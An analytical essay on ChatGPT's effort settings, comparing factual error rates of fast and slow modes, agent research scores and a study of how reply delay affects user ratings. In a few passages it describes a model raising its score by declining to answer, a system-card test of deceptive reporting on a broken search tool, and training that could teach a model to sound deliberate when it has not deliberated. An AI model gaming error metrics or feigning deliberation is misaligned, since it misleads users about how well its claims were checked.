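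By November 2026, paying users could run GPT-6 Sol at four levels (Instant, Medium, High and Extra High), and a fifth level, Pro, used the larger GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* also shows that little automatic routing remained. Business accounts had a setting that let ChatGPT add thinking while Instant was selected, but Plus and Pro subscribers on the web chose the level themselves. Free users still had the Think button. The help page lists their model as GPT-5.6 Luna, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna.

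Manual control requires users to guess in advance whether a question needs checking. A request for a date or a drug dose looks simple, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell when the model is likely to get it wrong.

GPT-6 also doesn't always finish its reasoning and tool use before it starts a reply, and it can include later findings further down. The user starts reading sooner, but the opening lines may appear before the model has finished checking them. The model could correct them later in the answer, but a user who stops reading early would miss the correction.

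Some fast options speed up the same model without reducing its reasoning. Anthropic's fast mode does this, as does "Astra Ultrafast", a faster service tier for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tools for longer work and coding. OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan with Astra Ultrafast in September 2026.

### Factual errors in GPT-5 and its predecessors

OpenAI compared the fast and slow GPT-5 models with two earlier models on real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. The last column is calculated from the share of incorrect claims and the number of correct ones, so it is approximate.

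| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (slow) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 (slow, earlier) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o (fast, earlier) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5's slow model had less than half the error rate of its fast model and made more correct claims. In the previous generation, the reasoning model o3 made incorrect claims about as often as the faster GPT-4o, and slightly more of its responses contained a major error. GPT-5's fast model also did better than o3, so whatever OpenAI changed between generations mattered more here than whether the model reasoned at length.

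The GPT-5 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking are different models. With browsing on, the slow model may also have looked up more sources. Some of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o might come from leaving things out, since it made about 13% fewer correct claims per response. But its incorrect claims fell by nearly 40%, so shorter answers don't explain all of the improvement.

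### Fast models since GPT-5

Error rates in the fast models continued to fall. The Verge (2026) reported in May that, according to company figures, GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

In August, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly another 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on all three of OpenAI's prompt sets: the high-stakes prompts, the flagged conversations, and prompts representing ordinary conversations with many factual claims. Luna's error rate fell by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the other two sets. If the tests for the two updates were comparable, Sol makes about a fifth as many errors on high-stakes prompts as GPT-5.3 Instant did (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19).

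These percentages can't be combined with the 9.6% for gpt-5-main. OpenAI chose the later prompts because models were likely to get them wrong, and warns that the results don't show how often errors occur in normal use. A language model with web access graded the responses.

OpenAI's announcement gives a larger reduction for Sol, 68%, but this counts financial, medical and legal responses with at least one error. That measure depends on how much a model writes. If a response contains n claims, each with an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

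1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each response makes ten claims and 5% of claims are wrong, 40% of responses contain an error. Cutting responses to eight claims lowers this to 34% at the same error rate per claim. If that rate also falls by 60%, to 2%, only 15% of responses contain an error. Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on HealthBench, a test of health advice, but slightly longer on a version for clinicians. Shorter answers could explain a small part of the improvement, but not most of it. They can't easily explain the May improvement, because GPT-5.5 Instant wrote longer answers than GPT-5.3 Instant on the same health tests.

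This progress shows that a fast mode can become much more accurate. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning, since OpenAI doesn't publish how many reasoning tokens its Instant settings use and a newer one may use more than an older one. OpenAI attributes Sol's gain to better use of the sources it finds, which suggests that looking things up matters even for quick answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the October models, again covers hallucinations in cases flagged by users. Its section on deceptive interactions with users includes a test named "Broken Search Tool", which presumably checks whether a model reports that a search has failed. An ordinary count of factual errors would not measure this directly.

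### What the error rates leave out

A model asked for a date it doesn't know could state a wrong date flatly, give the same date with a warning that it is unsure, or decline to answer. The system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August GPT-5.6 models describe a grader that looks for factual errors, but don't say whether a warning affects the grade. Declining produces no error, so a model can improve its score either by knowing more or by answering less. The GPT-5 comparison partly guards against rewarding fewer answers by counting correct claims, while both measures in the two later cards are error rates.

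The cards also don't report stated confidence, so they don't show whether users could tell which claims to doubt. The remaining errors may even do more harm if people see fewer mistakes and stop checking.

In OpenAI's example of a better answer, the newer model sounds more certain. A user asks whether it is possible to bike to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant begins "Probably yes" and later warns that coastal mist could leave the rider damp. GPT-5.6 Sol begins "Yes — you should stay dry" and doesn't mention mist. OpenAI prefers Sol's reply because it answers the real question first and keeps only the details the rider needs. The firmer wording may be justified, since the forecast shows almost no rain. But neither a single promotional example nor a test that counts only errors can show whether Sol is equally firm when the evidence is weak.

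The August update made a cleaner test possible because GPT-5.6 Sol runs at every slider position below Pro. A researcher could ask it the same questions at Instant and at High and record its errors, its stated confidence and how often it declines. Effort changed how readily several other models declined factual questions, so the slider could also change how readily Sol does. The August card instead compares Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was trained differently. OpenAI also trained Sol to give "more focused answers", but doesn't say whether that training used a length penalty.

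### Effort settings and research habits

A lower effort setting can also reduce checking outside the chain of reasoning. When FutureSearch, a company that sells AI agents for research and forecasting, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on web research at low effort, it noticed that the model made fewer tool calls, did less to check its first findings against other sources, and seemed to ignore instructions to reason thoroughly. At medium effort, the model followed the instructions about when and how to search.

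FutureSearch had expected the effort setting to work like OpenAI's and Google's, which mainly limit how much a model thinks. It acknowledges that Anthropic's documentation explained the difference. The observation comes from reading logs and includes no counts, so it shows that low effort can reduce checking in this model but not by how much.

FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares four models' scores on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or verifying a fact.

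| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 54.9% | $0.31 | 413 s |
| | High | 54.8% | $0.46 | 375 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Low | 53.1% | $0.24 | 159 s |
| | High | 55.0% | $0.55 | 461 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 49.9% | $0.05 | 390 s |
| | High | 47.9% | $0.14 | 631 s |
| GPT-5 | Low | 49.6% | $0.25 | 526 s |
| | Medium | 48.6% | $0.35 | 469 s |
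| | High | 48.1% | $0.39 | 582 s |

FutureSearch's figures show that GPT-5 scored 1.5 points lower with more effort. That is about 3% of its score, though FutureSearch describes it as a 3-point loss. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to improve. It gained 1.9 points but took almost three times as long.

All of these differences are small for a test of this size. If each task were scored right or wrong, a score near 50% on 150 tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points. Comparing two settings on the same tasks is more precise, but FutureSearch gives no margins of error, so GPT-5's loss and Opus 4.6's gain could both be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that extra effort made little difference to accuracy on these tasks. Opus 4.6 apparently lost few correct answers by skipping cross-checks at low effort.

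FutureSearch suggests that models set to higher effort doubt good early findings, follow marginal sources and add too many qualifications to simple answers. If so, extra effort makes these agents less assertive, whereas Mei and colleagues found the opposite on questions that models kept getting wrong. FutureSearch didn't measure confidence or count qualifications, so this is a guess.

The times also show that higher effort doesn't reliably mean a longer wait when a model uses tools. Opus 4.5 finished sooner at high effort than at low, and GPT-5 was quickest at medium, so users can't assume that an agent has thought harder because it took longer.

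### How waiting affects users' ratings

Many people assume that a slower reply reflects more thought, even when the model has done nothing extra. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to complete three short tasks with a chatbot. Half worked on creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half on advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who struggled to focus. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and the program held them back until the delay was over. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

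Participants then rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 7. Average thoughtfulness was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Both longer delays differed significantly from the shortest one. The results for usefulness were weaker, with averages of 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and ratings after 20 seconds that did not differ significantly from either. The paper's summary overstates these results by reporting that people found 2-second replies less useful than 20-second ones.

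The effects are small, and the researchers tested seven ratings, which makes a chance finding more likely. After a strict correction for seven tests, the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) would just remain significant, but the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, including trust. People also sent about the same number of prompts and copied text about as often at every delay.

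Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 45% wrote that the delay made little or no difference to them. Some suspected a technical fault, especially after long waits for advice. The tasks had no single right answer, so people might react differently to a slow reply when they want a fact.

If user ratings feed into training, they can reward the appearance of checking. Suppose the fast and slow modes answer some kind of question equally well, but people rate the slow replies as more thoughtful because they waited for them. A router trained on those ratings will learn to send such questions to the slow mode. A provider could get the same higher ratings by adding a pause during which the model does no computation.

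Raters' bias against fast replies has less effect when training compares replies that took equally long. If every reply arrives after 2 seconds and loses 0.3 points for seeming hasty, the best one still ranks first. But when training combines ratings of replies with different wait times, the points gained by waiting can end up rewarding other features of slow replies, such as their length or tone. A model that learned this tone could also use it in Instant mode, and sound as if it had deliberated when it had not.

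OpenAI's description of the GPT-5 router shows that user preferences helped train a product with fast and slow modes. OpenAI doesn't say there whether it adjusted those preferences for waiting time, or whether ratings from the slider now help train the model itself. The router also learned from measured correctness, which should counteract the bias on questions with checkable answers but would help much less with slogans or advice to a coworker, the kinds of task that Tan and colleagues' participants were rating.
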